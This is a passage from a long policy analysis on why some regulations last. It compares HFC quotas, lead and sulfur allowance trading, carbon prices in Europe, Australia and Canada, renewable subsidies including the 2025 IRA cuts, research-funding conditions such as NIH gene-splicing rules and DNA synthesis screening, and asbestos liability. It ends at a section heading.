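The equipment makers had already spent money on the transition. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick 2026) reports that HillPhoenix, which makes supermarket systems that run on carbon dioxide, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to meet the original dates. John Hurst, who runs the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, complained in the same article that the EPA was rewarding companies that had not invested. His group, formerly the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, started in 1980 to stop a quota on CFCs and is now in court to preserve limits on their successors.

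The contractors had invested less, but the quota gave them a reason to care about the supermarkets' exemption. If supermarkets use more HFCs, the gas that contractors need to repair home air conditioners becomes more expensive. Under an ordinary product standard, one industry's exemption costs other industries nothing, so they usually ignore it.

Contractors and distributors defend the limits they have already paid to meet but resist new ones. ACCA's lawsuit does not challenge the part of the May rule that removed a deadline for installing older home air conditioners already in stock, a change ACCA had asked for. ACCA also wants Congress to block stricter state rules that could push contractors towards flammable refrigerants such as propane. The distributors' association supported the AIM Act, then sued the EPA for overreach in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cooling and Heating Groups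 Sue EPA for ‘Overreach’ in HFC Rule* (2021).

*The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) reports that ALTA Refrigeration, a Georgia company that builds cold-storage systems, is suing because it thinks the EPA did not relax the rules enough. Vice President Vance visited its factory in August 2025. That year ALTA (2025) also asked California for an 18-month exemption from the state's limit of 150 to redesign its product for a different refrigerant. The company has also asked to defend the rollback against the other challengers, as have four trade associations that include food retailers.

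In August, two of the industry groups asked the court to expedite the case (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). Under their proposed schedule, the court would hear arguments by December 2026 and could rule as early as 2027. They argue that the AIM Act requires a year's wait before such changes take effect, whereas the EPA allowed 60 days. They want a quick ruling because that argument may no longer matter after a year. The case was still pending in November, and the weaker limits have applied since July 27.

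The prohibition in this case weakened while the quota held, which seems to support the claim that channeling lasts longer. But Congress wrote the quota and an agency wrote the product limits, which alone could explain the result. Congress also wrote the ban on PCBs, and that has lasted too.

### Lead credits and sulfur allowances

American refiners added lead to petrol because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. The EPA began limiting it in the 1970s, partly to protect children and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. From late 1982 leaded petrol could contain an average of at most 1.1 grams of lead a gallon. A refinery that made a million gallons with 0.8 grams each earned credits for 300,000 grams, which it could sell to a refinery that was still above the limit.

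The limit fell to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. The EPA also let refiners save credits for later, so many cut lead early and used the saved credits to meet the later limits. Trading ended in 1987, after which every refinery had to meet the limit itself. Congress then banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. By then almost nobody was selling it, so the ban met little resistance.

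Early in 1982 the Reagan administration was considering looser limits on lead in petrol to help small refiners. Doctors objected, and so did some large refiners that had already paid for equipment to reduce lead. The EPA tightened the limits instead. Trading lead allowances then gave small refiners a cheaper way to comply, which weakened their case for an exemption.

Sulfur dioxide trading also began well. Congress gave power companies free allowances, based largely on how much fuel they had burned in the 1980s, and from 2000 capped emissions at roughly half the 1980 level. Plants cut pollution for much less than most forecasters had predicted, partly because low-sulfur coal from Wyoming was cheap to ship by rail. Power-plant emissions fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to 5 million in 2010.

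By then the market was collapsing. New research had shown that fine particles from sulfur pollution killed more people than was understood in 1990. Congress failed to pass a tighter cap, so in 2005 the EPA tried to achieve the same result by requiring eastern power plants to surrender more allowances for each ton they emitted. The price of an allowance reached about $1,600. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had exceeded its powers, partly because trading across a wide region did not guarantee that each state would stop polluting its neighbours. The EPA's replacement rule created new allowances with tight limits on interstate trading, which left the old ones almost worthless.

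Power companies had saved up millions of these allowances, and some had installed expensive filters expecting to sell their surplus. This did not protect the market, because an allowance is worth only what the current rule makes it worth, whereas a factory keeps some value if the government changes a rule. The power companies were also buyers, so a company that lost money on its saved allowances could now buy new ones for almost nothing.

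### The European carbon market

In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy. EU tax laws need the agreement of every member government, and the proposal failed. The Commission turned to an emissions market because it counted as environmental law, which a large majority could pass. The market opened in 2005 for power plants and heavy industry.

Governments issued too many early allowances and gave nearly all of them away. The price fell from about €30 in April 2006 to almost nothing by the end of 2007. Power companies still profited, because they raised electricity prices to reflect the market value of allowances they had received free. After the financial crisis, lower industrial output created another surplus, and in 2013 the price fell below €5.

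The law survived those years, but it can't have changed much behavior at that price. The low price may even have protected it, since few companies bother to fight a rule that costs them little. Governments later withdrew surplus allowances and lowered the cap faster. The price passed €100 in early 2023, and by 2024 emissions from the covered plants were about half their 2005 level.

Most power companies have had to buy their allowances since 2013, and the sales have earned governments more than €200 billion. Finance ministries therefore have a stake in the market, as do companies that built low-carbon plants. Heavy industry kept most of its free allowances for longer, which gave it less reason to press for repeal. The EU is now gradually replacing those free allowances with a charge on imports from countries with weaker carbon pricing, which loosely resembles the Montreal trade limits.

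Politicians have been more nervous about extending the carbon market to households. In 2023 the EU agreed to create a second market, covering petrol and heating fuel, to start in 2027. By the end of 2025 governments and Parliament had agreed to postpone it to 2028.

### The carbon prices that voters ended

Australia introduced a carbon price of A$23 a tonne in July 2012. Several hundred large emitters paid it directly, and motorists did not pay it at the petrol pump. It was due to become a trading scheme in 2015. Before the 2010 election, the prime minister, Julia Gillard, had promised that there would be no carbon tax under her government. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, campaigned to "axe the tax". He won the 2013 election, and his government repealed the carbon price in July 2014.

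The government had used much of the revenue from the carbon price for income-tax cuts and higher pensions. These benefits should have built support for the price, but Abbott promised to keep most of them after repealing it.

Canada's consumer carbon charge began in 2019 at C$20 a tonne in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own, and rose to C$80 by 2024, or about 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol. The government returned most of the money to households in regular payments, and the parliamentary budget office found that most families got back more than the charge cost them directly. Many of those families did not believe they had. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues reported in 2022 that Canadians tended to underestimate their payments, and that telling them the true amount did little to increase their support.

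In 2023 the government exempted home heating oil for three years, mainly to help households in the Atlantic provinces. People who heated with gas then asked why they were still paying. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, borrowed Abbott's slogan and built a large lead in the polls. In March 2025 Mark Carney became Liberal prime minister and cut the rate to zero on his first day, before facing an election. The carbon price for large industrial plants stayed in force.

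### Visibility, allowances and sunk investment

The durable quotas and taxes put their costs on companies first. Refiners paid for lead credits, and few drivers knew the program existed. Even the American tax on CFCs, which multiplied the price of the chemical, added little to the price of a new refrigerator. Canada's charge, by contrast, appeared at every petrol station and rose on a date known in advance.

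How visible a tax is depends partly on politicians, though. Australian households never received a separate bill for carbon, yet Abbott made the price the main subject of an election. A visible tax can also survive. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, at a rate that now exceeds €100 a tonne, and drivers pay it on petrol. The government started with a lower rate, cut other taxes at the same time and long gave industry a discount. It also had many years to raise the rate before carbon taxes became a familiar campaign target elsewhere.

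Free allowances can persuade opponents to accept a program when it starts, as they did in the United States and Europe. The sulfur market showed that the allowances' value is a poor guarantee that the program will last. Free allowances may also reduce companies' opposition without making them supporters. A refrigerant importer with a free allocation has a reason to want the HFC quota to continue, but some importers went to court over how the EPA divided the quota.

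Companies that have invested in equipment seem to defend regulations most actively. Large refiners opposed weaker lead limits, and manufacturers with new factories are fighting the HFC delay. Australia's carbon price did not last long enough for many firms to make investments that depended on it, and Canadian families who received rebates stood to lose only the payment. But the manufacturers have not yet saved the HFC limits. They failed to persuade the EPA, and even a victory in court may come too late to recover the orders they lose in the meantime.

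Canada offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same government kept its carbon price on industry and cancelled its other one. Under the industrial price, a plant pays only for emissions above a benchmark for its type of product, and a plant that beats the benchmark earns credits it can sell. This price may have survived because it is hard for voters to see or because the cleanest plants would lose income from credits without it, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. Australia now has a similar scheme, which Abbott's party designed and a Labor government tightened. Since 2023 it has required about 200 of the country's largest industrial sites to meet falling emissions limits or buy credits.

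## Public money with conditions: subsidies, research grants and procurement

Australia and Canada dropped their carbon prices partly because voters resented paying them. A government can avoid some of that resentment by using conditional subsidies, research grants or its own purchasing to pay firms to act more safely. Firms then compete to meet the terms, because otherwise the money will go to their rivals.

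Conditions on public money bind only those who want the money. Suppose a safety rule costs a laboratory $100,000 a year to follow. A university that would otherwise lose $2 million in grants will follow it, but a company that could get only $50,000 will turn the money down and work as it likes. Conditions therefore work best where the government is the main funder or customer, and worst against rich private firms. They also work only while the government keeps providing the money.

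### The American wind credit

In 1992 Congress created a tax credit for wind power, worth 1.5 cents for each kilowatt-hour that a new wind farm generated in its first ten years. US wind capacity then grew from less than 1.5 gigawatts to more than 45 by the end of 2011, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012). State laws that required utilities to buy renewable power also contributed.

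But Congress gave the credit an end date, and between 1999 and 2004 it let the credit expire three times before renewing it retroactively. Developers rushed to finish projects before each deadline and built little the next year. The same thing happened when the credit was due to end in December 2012. Breaking Energy's *Desperately Seeking Stability* (2014) reports that installations fell from a record 13,131 megawatts that year to 1,087 in 2013, even though Congress renewed the credit at the start of 2013.

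The lapse caused only part of the fall. Before the deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Renewable Electricity* collected forecasts that put 2013 installations at 1 to 2 gigawatts without the credit and only 2 to 4 with it. The forecasts with the credit were low partly because developers had already brought projects forward.

Barradale's *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* traces the slumps to bargaining between wind developers and the utilities that buy their power. For example, if wind power costs 5 cents a kilowatt-hour to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents, a developer who is certain of the credit can sell at 3 cents. If the credit has ended permanently, the developer charges 5 cents, and a utility that values the power that highly will pay. While renewal is in doubt, lenders assume the credit won't be renewed, so the developer still needs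 5 cents. But the utility won't pay more than 3, because a later renewal would give the developer the other 2 cents as a windfall. Both sides therefore delay the deal until the credit's future is settled, and no wind farms are built in the meantime.

The slumps may therefore show more about the effects of uncertainty than about whether wind power needed the credit. In Barradale's 2006 survey of people who had attended wind industry conferences, only 9% thought that losing the credit permanently would stop all new projects, but respondents on average expected only a third as many projects as there would be with it.

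An end date also means that a law's supporters need a majority in Congress to renew it, instead of its opponents needing one to repeal it. The wind industry secured renewals for three decades, often for only a year or two at a time.

### Guaranteed prices in Germany and Spain

Germany offered its developers more certainty. From 1991 utilities had to buy renewable power at a price linked to the retail price, and a 2000 law gave each new plant a fixed price for 20 years. Customers covered the extra cost through a surcharge on their electricity bills, so the program needed no money from the annual budget. In 1997 the government proposed lower payments for wind power. Machinery makers, metalworkers, farmers and church groups joined environmentalists in opposing the cut, and it failed narrowly in committee.

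The program became expensive as it grew. The surcharge rose from about 2 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2010 to nearly 7 cents in 2017. The government lowered the prices for new plants, made large projects bid against one another for support, and in 2022 moved the cost from electricity bills to the federal budget. It did not change the prices it had already promised. Renewables supplied about 6% of German electricity in 2000 and more than half in 2023.

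Companies and unions probably did more to defend the program than homeowners with solar panels did. *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes* followed the same people over several years in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Those who began living with solar panels did not become more interested in politics or change their party, their left-right position, or their trust in government.

Spain broke its promises to existing solar plants. In 2007 it offered them more than 40 euro cents a kilowatt-hour for 25 years, with no effective limit on how many could claim it. The government had planned for about 400 megawatts by 2010, and developers built more than six times that in 2008 alone. Spain was also holding electricity bills below the cost of running the system, which left a debt of nearly €30 billion by 2013. The government limited the hours for which the plants could earn the high price,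 and in 2013 it replaced the promised prices with payments set to give them what it considered a reasonable return.

Spanish courts upheld the subsidy cuts. Foreign investors brought about 50 claims under an international energy treaty and won more than €1 billion in awards, which Spain has resisted paying. Domestic investors could not use the treaty. The Spanish program collapsed mainly because of its cost, although thousands of investors had strong reasons to defend it.

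### What Congress cut in 2025

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is the hardest test of the idea that subsidies create their own defenders. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) gives an estimate of up to $730 billion over ten years for the act's tax incentives. No Republican voted for the act, but its designers hoped that factories and jobs in Republican areas would protect it. About 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs were due to go to Republican districts, according to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*.

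In January 2025, with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House, Mihan and Fankhauser identified 32 Republican representatives who might oppose full repeal. In May the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that cut the credits, so a few of the 32 could have stopped it. Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex* reports that 14 Republicans still in the House had signed a letter the previous August asking to keep the credits, and that all of them voted for the bill. President Trump signed the final version on July 4.

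The two parts of the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) set out the changes.

| Tax credit | What Congress did in July 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| New wind and solar farms | Ended it unless construction began by July 4, 2026 or the plant is running by the end of 2027 |
| Electric vehicles | Ended it for vehicles bought after September 30, 2025 |
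| Home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended it after 2025 |
| Hydrogen | Moved the deadline for starting construction from the end of 2032 to the end of 2027 |
| Making clean energy parts | Kept it with new restrictions, but ended it sooner for wind parts |
| New nuclear, geothermal and other zero-emission plants | Kept it in full for construction begun before 2033, with limits on foreign ties |
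| Carbon capture | Kept it, and raised it by about 40% for carbon that companies reuse |
| Clean fuels | Extended it from 2027 to 2029, but lowered the maximum for aviation fuel |

Whether the law survived depends on whether one looks at the number of credits or their size. Bittle (2026), in *Biden's climate law is dead. The energy transition might not be*, writes that Congress repealed almost all the main subsidies. Bermel (2026), in *Glass Half Full*, points out that most of the credits remain. Both are roughly right, because Congress ended several of the largest credits and kept many smaller ones.

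Bermel modeled the power sector under current policy and found that, on average over 2025 to 2035, the country would still get 74% of the new clean capacity and 67% of the emissions cuts expected on its previous path. These shares count everything added since 2021, including plants that were already running. The model leaves out the administration's efforts to block wind and solar projects, and Bermel expects less construction up to 2028 than it projects. Much of the loss in emissions cuts comes from the repeal of power-plant regulations that would have closed most coal plants, rather than the loss of the credits.

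Early market data look worse for the technologies that lost the most subsidy. Axios' *Clean energy hurt but resilient one year after GOP budget law* (2026) reports that electric vehicles made up 5.9% of new US car sales in the second quarter of 2026, down about two percentage points from a year earlier. One research firm forecast 42% less new wind capacity through 2035 than it had before the law.

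### Why new factories did not protect the credits

Breakthrough Journal argues that the votes disprove the theory behind the law, but local businesses have sometimes swayed Congress on clean energy. In a 2023 House vote on solar tariffs, 12 Democrats and 8 Republicans broke with their parties. CSIS found that each solar factory in a district more than doubled the likelihood that its representative would vote for the tariffs, which helped explain which Democrats defected. That vote was only about tariffs, which divided the solar industry, whereas in 2025 a Republican who wanted to save the credits had to block the president's whole tax and spending program. Buddy Carter of Georgia had seven projects and 4,462 jobs linked to the law in his district, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. He voted for the cuts and praised the bill for securing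 the border.

Another explanation is that voters did not know whom to thank. In *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,026 American adults in 2024 and compared people in the same state who lived at different distances from new projects. The nearest fifth were about 6 percentage points more likely to have noticed a project than the farthest fifth, but no more likely to credit the Biden administration, though the survey could have missed a small effect. Overall, 41% of people thought Biden was responsible, eight points fewer than credited their governor. In Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden’s Big Climate Law Failed*, Gazmararian recalls that a local politician in West Virginia, asked who was responsible for a new battery factory, jokingly credited the governor's pet, Baby Dog, which had its own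 seat at public ceremonies.

More credit for Biden might not have saved the law. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the authors think public opinion played no part in the partial repeal, since one party passed the law and the other cut it. Gazmararian also warns that tying projects to Biden's name could have turned Republican communities against them.

Timing probably hurt the law as well, because it was less than three years old and Patashnik thinks programs are most vulnerable in their first decade. Factories that were planned but not yet built had no workers to call their representatives. Congress also let wind and solar farms begun before 2025 keep their credits, so most of the losses fell on projects that nobody had started. Repeal therefore stranded little of what owners had already invested, and Patashnik thinks the risk of stranding such investment protects a policy.

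Republicans needed savings to offset their tax cuts, and the credits had no overall cap, so their cost rose as more taxpayers claimed them. *Repeal the IRA in the Reconciliation Bill* (2025), by the American Energy Alliance, which campaigned against the law, put the ten-year cost of the IRA's energy subsidies at between $936 billion and $1.97 trillion. Figures from the Congressional Research Service imply that ending the three credits for buying electric vehicles will save about $190 billion through 2034.

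Cost can't explain everything Congress kept. The changes to the fuel credits alone will add $25.7 billion to deficits, and they benefit farmers and fuel producers in Republican states. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress’s “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) notes that geothermal power shares technology with the oil and gas industry and that Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, defended it. Nuclear power had support in both parties. An industry that gains from a policy seems to protect it best when the party in power already sees that industry as an ally.

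### Did subsidies make solar power cheap?

A subsidy's effect can outlast its repeal if it has made a substitute cheaper. Solar panels are the usual example, since their price has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s. But many technologies become cheaper without policy support, and sceptics suspect that general progress in materials and manufacturing caused most of the decline in solar prices.

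Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market caused about 60% of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. They attributed savings from bigger factories and companies' own research to the larger market, so their estimate would be too high if companies would have made some of those improvements anyway.

Statistics on past costs can't easily show whether growing production lowers costs, because production usually grows at a steady rate and so rises in step with time. A 2013 study of 62 technologies by Béla Nagy and colleagues found that the passage of time predicted costs almost as well as total production did. Wartime offers a better test, because armies order more planes and trucks whether or not prices are falling. François Lafond and colleagues studied American production in the Second World War and attributed roughly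 half of the fall in costs to growing production.

Subsidies therefore probably made solar power cheap sooner, though how much sooner is uncertain. Bermel calls solar "credit-sensitive but not credit-dependent". In Bermel's model, the country still adds 80% of the large-scale solar capacity it would have added under the old policies, but only 47% of the onshore wind.

### Gene-splicing rules attached to grants

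Research grants can carry safety rules too. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments in gene splicing, a new way of joining DNA from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed rules that required stronger barriers for riskier experiments and prohibited a few.

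An institution that takes NIH money for gene-splicing research must apply the NIH rules to all its gene splicing, including work that others pay for. A company without such grants may ignore them. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered bills to extend the rules to everyone, but scientists lobbied against the bills and none passed. Many companies followed the rules voluntarily, and in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for every laboratory in the city.

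The NIH could punish people who broke the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used spliced genes to treat two patients in Israel and Italy without the required approval. He still depended on American grants, and the NIH withdrew some of them.

The NIH's rules on gene splicing are still in force after 50 years, although they are far less strict. The agency began relaxing them in 1978 as experiments suggested the danger was smaller than feared, and by the early 1980s most gene splicing needed little more than ordinary laboratory care. In 2019 the NIH ended its own review of individual gene therapy trials, which drug regulators were also checking.

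Because the NIH could loosen the rules without going to Congress, biologists had less reason to campaign to abolish them. Universities already had committees and staff to apply the rules, and compliance cost little compared with the grants at stake. The rules also helped scientists argue that a stricter law was unnecessary. Much of the loosening followed new evidence, so it was not simply a defeat for the rules.

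### Funding bans on embryo and pathogen research

Since 1996 Congress has included a clause in the yearly health spending law forbidding federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Both parties have renewed it. But private funders and states can still pay for the research. In 1998 James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells with funding from a company, Geron. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion of state money for stem cell research.

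The clause that blocks embryo editing in the United States by restricting drug regulators is also temporary, but it affects privately funded researchers too, because nobody may start a clinical trial without the regulators' permission.

Presidents have repeatedly changed the rules on research with stem cells that others have already taken from embryos. George W. Bush limited federal funding in 2001 to cell lines that already existed, and Barack Obama lifted the limit in 2009. Congress left its clause in place throughout.

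The rules on risky pathogen research have changed even more often. In 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. The Trump administration lifted the pause in 2017 and required a special review instead. The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024. On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, Trump ordered a halt to funding for what the order called dangerous research of this kind and told officials to write a new policy. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, and none directly bound a laboratory that worked without federal money.

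### Energy Star and low-carbon materials

In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met Energy Star, an EPA standard for equipment that uses little power when idle. The government was the world's largest computer buyer, and the power-saving feature cost little to add. Manufacturers had no reason to design a separate, more wasteful machine for other buyers, so private customers got the feature too.

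Clinton replaced the order with a broader one in 1999. In 2005 Congress wrote a similar requirement into law, with exceptions where a suitable product is unavailable or not worth its cost. In 2025 the Trump administration planned to end the Energy Star program. Many manufacturers objected because the label helps them sell their products, and Congress kept funding the program in its 2026 budget.

The federal effort to buy low-carbon steel, concrete, asphalt and glass did not last as long. In December 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to favor such materials, and the Inflation Reduction Act later provided more than $4 billion for using them in public buildings and roads. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress later took back the money agencies had not committed. A similar California law, passed in 2017, is still in force and limits the emissions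 from making steel, glass and insulation for state projects.

Energy Star had several advantages over the low-carbon materials program. It was more than 30 years old when the administration tried to end it, it reduced agencies' electricity bills, and shoppers knew the label. Low-carbon materials often cost more for the same building, and their producers had only had three years to invest in supplying the government.

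### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply someone with parts of a dangerous virus. To prevent this, they can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The US government recommended this screening in 2010 but did not require it.

Biden's 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence led to a stronger rule. Scientists with federal research grants would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, under the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from the White House science office (OSTP). The office hoped other research funders would adopt the same condition. Suppliers who refused would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* points out, while those who complied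 would gain an advantage. At least one company, Molecular Assemblies, published a statement certifying its compliance, *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*.

The rule soon lost its legal basis. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* notes that Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. His May 2025 order on biological research directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the 2024 version, suppliers were to start checking much shorter pieces of DNA in October 2026.

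Trump's order called for stronger screening and for proposals to cover buyers without federal money. Both administrations supported screening, but scientists and suppliers could not be sure which rules would apply.

A buyer who pays privately can still go to a supplier that doesn't screen. This limit is especially serious here because someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, asked Congress to put the funding condition into law and extend screening to everyone else. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (June 2026), an open letter from scientists, security experts and former White House officials, also called for mandatory screening.

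### Statutes, budget clauses and executive orders

| Legal basis | Rule | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute without an end date | Energy Star purchasing; California's rule on building materials | In force since 2005 and 2017 |
| Tax statute | Wind credit; Inflation Reduction Act | Repeated lapses; large cuts after three years |
| Yearly budget clause | Ban on funding embryo research | Renewed every year since 1996 |
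| Agency's grant terms | Gene-splicing rules | In force since 1976, much relaxed |
| Executive order or White House policy | Low-carbon materials; DNA screening; pathogen research | Revoked or rewritten within a few years |

Executive orders have the worst record in these cases, unsurprisingly, since a new president can cancel them immediately. They can still be a useful first step. The Energy Star order lasted long enough for manufacturers and agencies to get used to it, and Congress then made the requirement permanent.

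Yearly budget clauses that forbid spending can last for decades. Congress has to pass spending laws anyway, and lawmakers can simply copy the clause from last year's text. But supporters of a yearly payment have to compete for money each time. Barradale notes that lenders seldom counted on a wind subsidy that depended on yearly appropriations and went to city-owned utilities, but they treated the tax credit as certain once a plant was running.

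A party with a narrow majority in Congress can write a subsidy into law more easily than a ban or a quota, but its opponents can also repeal the subsidy more easily when they take power. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to overcome opponents' delaying tactics, but certain budget bills need only a simple majority. Democrats used this budget procedure to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, and Republicans later used it to cut the act's subsidies. Congress generally can't use it to repeal a rule that has little effect on the budget, such as the ban on PCBs or the quota on HFCs.

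## Liability for harm

Unlike subsidies, liability doesn't depend on continued government funding, because the company that did the damage pays. Victims can also go to court without waiting for an agency to act. Liability can make a company more careful if it expects to pay for the harm it causes.

### How a possible lawsuit changes a decision today

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. If the owner must pay for all of it, the expected cost is $10 million a year. A new safety system would halve the risk and so save an expected $5 million a year. If the system costs $6 million a year, both the owner and society are better off without it, because it costs more than the damage it would be expected to prevent. If it costs $4 million, the owner buys it, even if no official knows the system exists.

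Now suppose the company is worth only $1 billion. Like the dry cleaner with few assets, it can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. Halving the risk would save it only $500,000, so it turns down the $4 million system. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $9 billion of harm. A legislature can partly fix this by making insurance compulsory, provided some insurer is willing to offer enough cover. If the company had to insure against the full $10 billion, and the insurer could check that the system was working, the premium should fall by about $5 million and the company would buy the system.

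Weak evidence also reduces the incentive to lower risk. If victims could prove who harmed them in only half of cases, even a rich company would expect to pay $5 million a year instead of $10 million. Halving the risk would then save it $2.5 million, so it too would reject the $4 million system.

Liability also deters less when harm takes decades to appear. A manager who discounts future costs at 10% a year would value a $1 billion bill due in 30 years at about $57 million today, and will probably have retired before it is due.

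The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) gives companies' inability to pay damages as one reason to prefer regulation. It also notes that lawsuits can be a cheaper way to control very unlikely harms, since regulators don't have to write rules for every remote danger. These two points conflict when an accident is both very unlikely and large enough to bankrupt the company.

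### Asbestos in the courts

For decades American asbestos companies had little to fear from lawsuits because their workers were covered by workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that barred them from suing their employers. The economist Michelle White, in *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts*, describes how producers lobbied for low payments and restrictive rules. Johns-Manville, the largest producer, examined its workers but, to limit claims, did not tell them when they had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs.

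Workers who installed asbestos products but weren't employed by the manufacturers could sue them, but at first they had to prove negligence. During the 1960s courts moved towards strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products sold without adequate warnings. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit, which struck down the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, upheld an award on that basis to Clarence Borel, an insulation worker.

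Lawyers then obtained evidence that the main producers had commissioned research in the 1930s, learned that asbestos was dangerous and kept the results secret. Juries began adding punitive damages, which insurance often doesn't cover, and many companies settled rather than risk a trial. Settlements made the cases cheap to bring, so lawyers looked for more clients.

By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had made asbestos claims against at least 8,400 companies and other organizations, according to a 2005 study by the research institute RAND. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on these claims. Of this, $21 billion went to defence costs, $19 billion to the claimants' lawyers and other costs, and about $30 billion, or 42%, to the claimants themselves. By mid-2004, at least 73 companies that had faced large numbers of claims had filed for bankruptcy, almost half of them since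 2000.

Over the same period the United States nearly stopped using asbestos. The figures below are for raw fibre and come from two US Geological Survey reports, *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026) and *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* (Virta, 2006).

| Year | US consumption (tonnes) |
| --- | --- |
| 1973 | 803,000, the highest ever |
| 2000 | 15,000 |
| 2003 | 4,650 |
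| 2023 | 150 |
| 2025 | 50 |

The EPA had banned a few uses, such as spraying asbestos onto buildings, but it did not ban imports of the fibre until 2024. By then consumption had fallen by more than 99.9%.

### How much of the fall was due to lawsuits?

White thinks liability did more than regulation to remove asbestos from the market. The workplace limit in force from 1976 still let a worker breathe in about 10 million fibres in an eight-hour day, but by the late 1970s manufacturers had taken asbestos out of many products. White compares the United States with Europe, where suing was harder. In 1986 Britain had four times as many cases of mesothelioma per person as the United States but only a fifth as many legal claims, partly because a claimant who lost had to pay the other side's costs. In White's account, European producers were slower to give up asbestos, and exposure fell sharply only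 when governments began banning it in the 1990s.

White's consumption figures fit this account poorly. Between 1970 and 1985, consumption per person fell by 82% in the United States, 84% in Britain, 79% in France and 72% in Germany. The European figures are rough, because White estimated them from the value of imports. Even so, something common to all four countries probably caused much of the decline, most likely the medical evidence and the public alarm that followed it. The United States moved ahead later, and by 1990 its consumption per person was 6% of the 1970 level, compared with about 14% in Britain and 15% in Germany.

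Lawsuits are also unlikely to explain the whole fall in asbestos use, because American consumption peaked in the year of the Borel ruling, before most of the lawsuits. Virta observes that demand had levelled off by the early 1970s because asbestos was becoming controversial and its markets had matured, though liability then helped push manufacturers towards substitutes such as fibreglass shingles and plastic pipe. *Courts as Policymakers*, a study of the litigation, attributes the fall to both closer regulation and successful lawsuits. Liability probably made the fall faster and more complete, but the fall would have been large without it.

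After the Fifth Circuit overturned the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, further cuts in asbestos use depended mostly on liability. Americans used another 274,570 tonnes from 1991 to 2010, about a third of what they had used in 1973 alone, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Ignominious Anniversary*. The Secretariat, a campaign group, regrets the loss of the ban but credits falling demand and companies' fear of liability with finally achieving what the ban had not. Liability worked more slowly than the ban would have, since the ban would have ended most of those uses by 1996, but companies could not get rid of liability by winning one case.

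### A late and expensive deterrent

Liability did little for people who had already inhaled asbestos dust. Asbestos diseases usually take 20 to 40 years to appear, and consumption kept rising for about four decades after producers learned of the danger. White concludes that neither liability nor regulation works well against such slow harm, because managers can profit for 20 years or more before anyone demands payment for it.

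The lawsuits also became less well targeted as they spread. When the main producers went bankrupt, lawyers turned to companies with weaker connections to asbestos, such as the baby-food maker Gerber, whose factories had contained some. By the late 1990s, more than 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and many of these claimants were not yet impaired. RAND warns that this spread undermines deterrence, because executives who think lawsuits have little to do with their conduct have no reason to change it.

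Bankruptcy has let some companies avoid full liability. Under a 1994 federal law, a company can transfer its asbestos claims to a trust and stay in business. The trust often pays only a small fraction of the claims' agreed value. Johnson & Johnson, which was far from insolvent, tried three times to settle claims over its talcum powder through a subsidiary's bankruptcy. A judge rejected the third attempt in March 2025.

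### Why Congress never replaced the asbestos lawsuits

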